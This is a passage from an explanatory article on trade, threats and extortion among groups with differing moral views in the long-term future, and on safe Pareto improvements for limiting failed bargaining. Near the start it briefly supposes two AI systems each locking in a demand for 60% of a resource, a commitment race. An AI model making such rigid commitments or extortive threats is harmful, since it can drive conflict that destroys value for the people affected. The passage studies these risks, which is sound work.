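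Bob could resolve never to pay. If Alice was sure he meant it, she would have no reason to threaten him. But she might not believe him, or might already have committed herself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, gives an example of how firm commitments can conflict. Two AI systems might each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either could check what the other had done.

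Threats of this kind do the least harm to a community that cares only about its own members, though somebody could still threaten its home. A linear group that gives equal weight to good and bad loses roughly in proportion to the resources that others spend on carrying out threats. Groups that weigh bad things heavily or count good and bad separately lose the most, as does the group that wants no torture anywhere. These groups are also the most tempting targets, because it takes very few resources to do something they would give up almost anything to prevent.

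Scruples are a further disadvantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. Those with the correct view could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

The obvious remedy is to outlaw threats, as most countries already do with blackmail and threats of violence. But existing laws mostly cover threats to commit crimes or to harm the victim directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that no legal system has yet managed to ban every threat that destroys value by somebody's standards, which suggests that it is very difficult to define such threats objectively. Groups that profit from threats might also reject such a law. Little has been published on the subject, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats makes them more likely, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they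 haven't studied it deeply.

### What trade can achieve for different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill bring these considerations together by asking whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, meaning one that achieves most of the possible value on the correct moral view. The answer depends on what that view is and on whether anyone carries out threats:

| If the correct moral view has... | A small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
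|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on value, with good and bad counted jointly and bad not weighing heavily | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but with bad weighing heavily | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| An upper limit, with good and bad counted separately and a limit on bad at least as large as the limit on good | Unlikely, and the future is worth nothing at best | Much more hopeful |
| The same, but with no limit on bad or a far larger one | Unlikely, and the future is probably worse than extinction | Much more hopeful |
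| No upper limit, and bad not weighing heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| No upper limit, and bad weighing heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

The right-hand column may overstate how good the outcome is on views that count good and bad separately. For the outcome to be that good, trade would also have to end nearly all the bad things that people do without threatening anyone, such as creating miserable digital servants.

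Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to them. They also want to give a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, much as an epsilon-magnanimous future would. How important this is depends on how to compare a modest ideal future on a bounded view with a vast one on an unbounded view, which they leave open.

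MacAskill's estimates give a rough idea of how much the possibility of compromise matters. In an earlier book, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he gives a best guess of 5–10% in the Forethought summary. He adds the large caveat that this more optimistic estimate sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering. Trade and threats also matter only if several groups have power and are free to deal with one another. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct view.

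### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Some researchers assume that bargaining will sometimes fail and look for ways to limit the damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced one approach in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used. For example, two rivals might agree to bargain as they otherwise would but, if the talks fail, to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. Or a group might adopt a harmless extra goal and respond to threats against it just as it would to threats against what it really cares about. A threatener would then have reason to target the harmless goal, and carrying out the threat would do little damage.

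Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* why the parties can't always agree on a compromise. In the game of Chicken, two players each hope that the other will swerve. If both expect to win, neither will accept a coin toss. But they might both accept a version of the game in which each player loses 2 points instead of 9 in a collision and no other outcome is worse for either player. The choices and incentives have the same structure as before, so neither has a reason to play differently.

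Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also make deals with an outside party, such improvements exist in almost any game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. This result doesn't cover two linear groups dividing a fixed number of galaxies, with no hybrid good and no risk of waste, because their payoffs do always add up to the same total. A contest for the whole universe might also leave no outside party to deal with.

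It is less clear whether the parties would choose these improvements, and the Center on Long-Term Risk describes several unsolved difficulties. A group may demand more if it expects failed bargaining to do less harm, and rivals who foresee this may refuse to take part. They might also bargain more aggressively against those who are willing. The parties could disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this would recreate the original bargaining problem.

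Early decisions could also rule out these improvements by accident. For instance, as a precaution, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a harmless extra goal to deflect threats. Where such methods work, they could make a carried-out threat much less terrible for Bob. But Alice might still extort just as many galaxies from him, because the methods are designed to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged.
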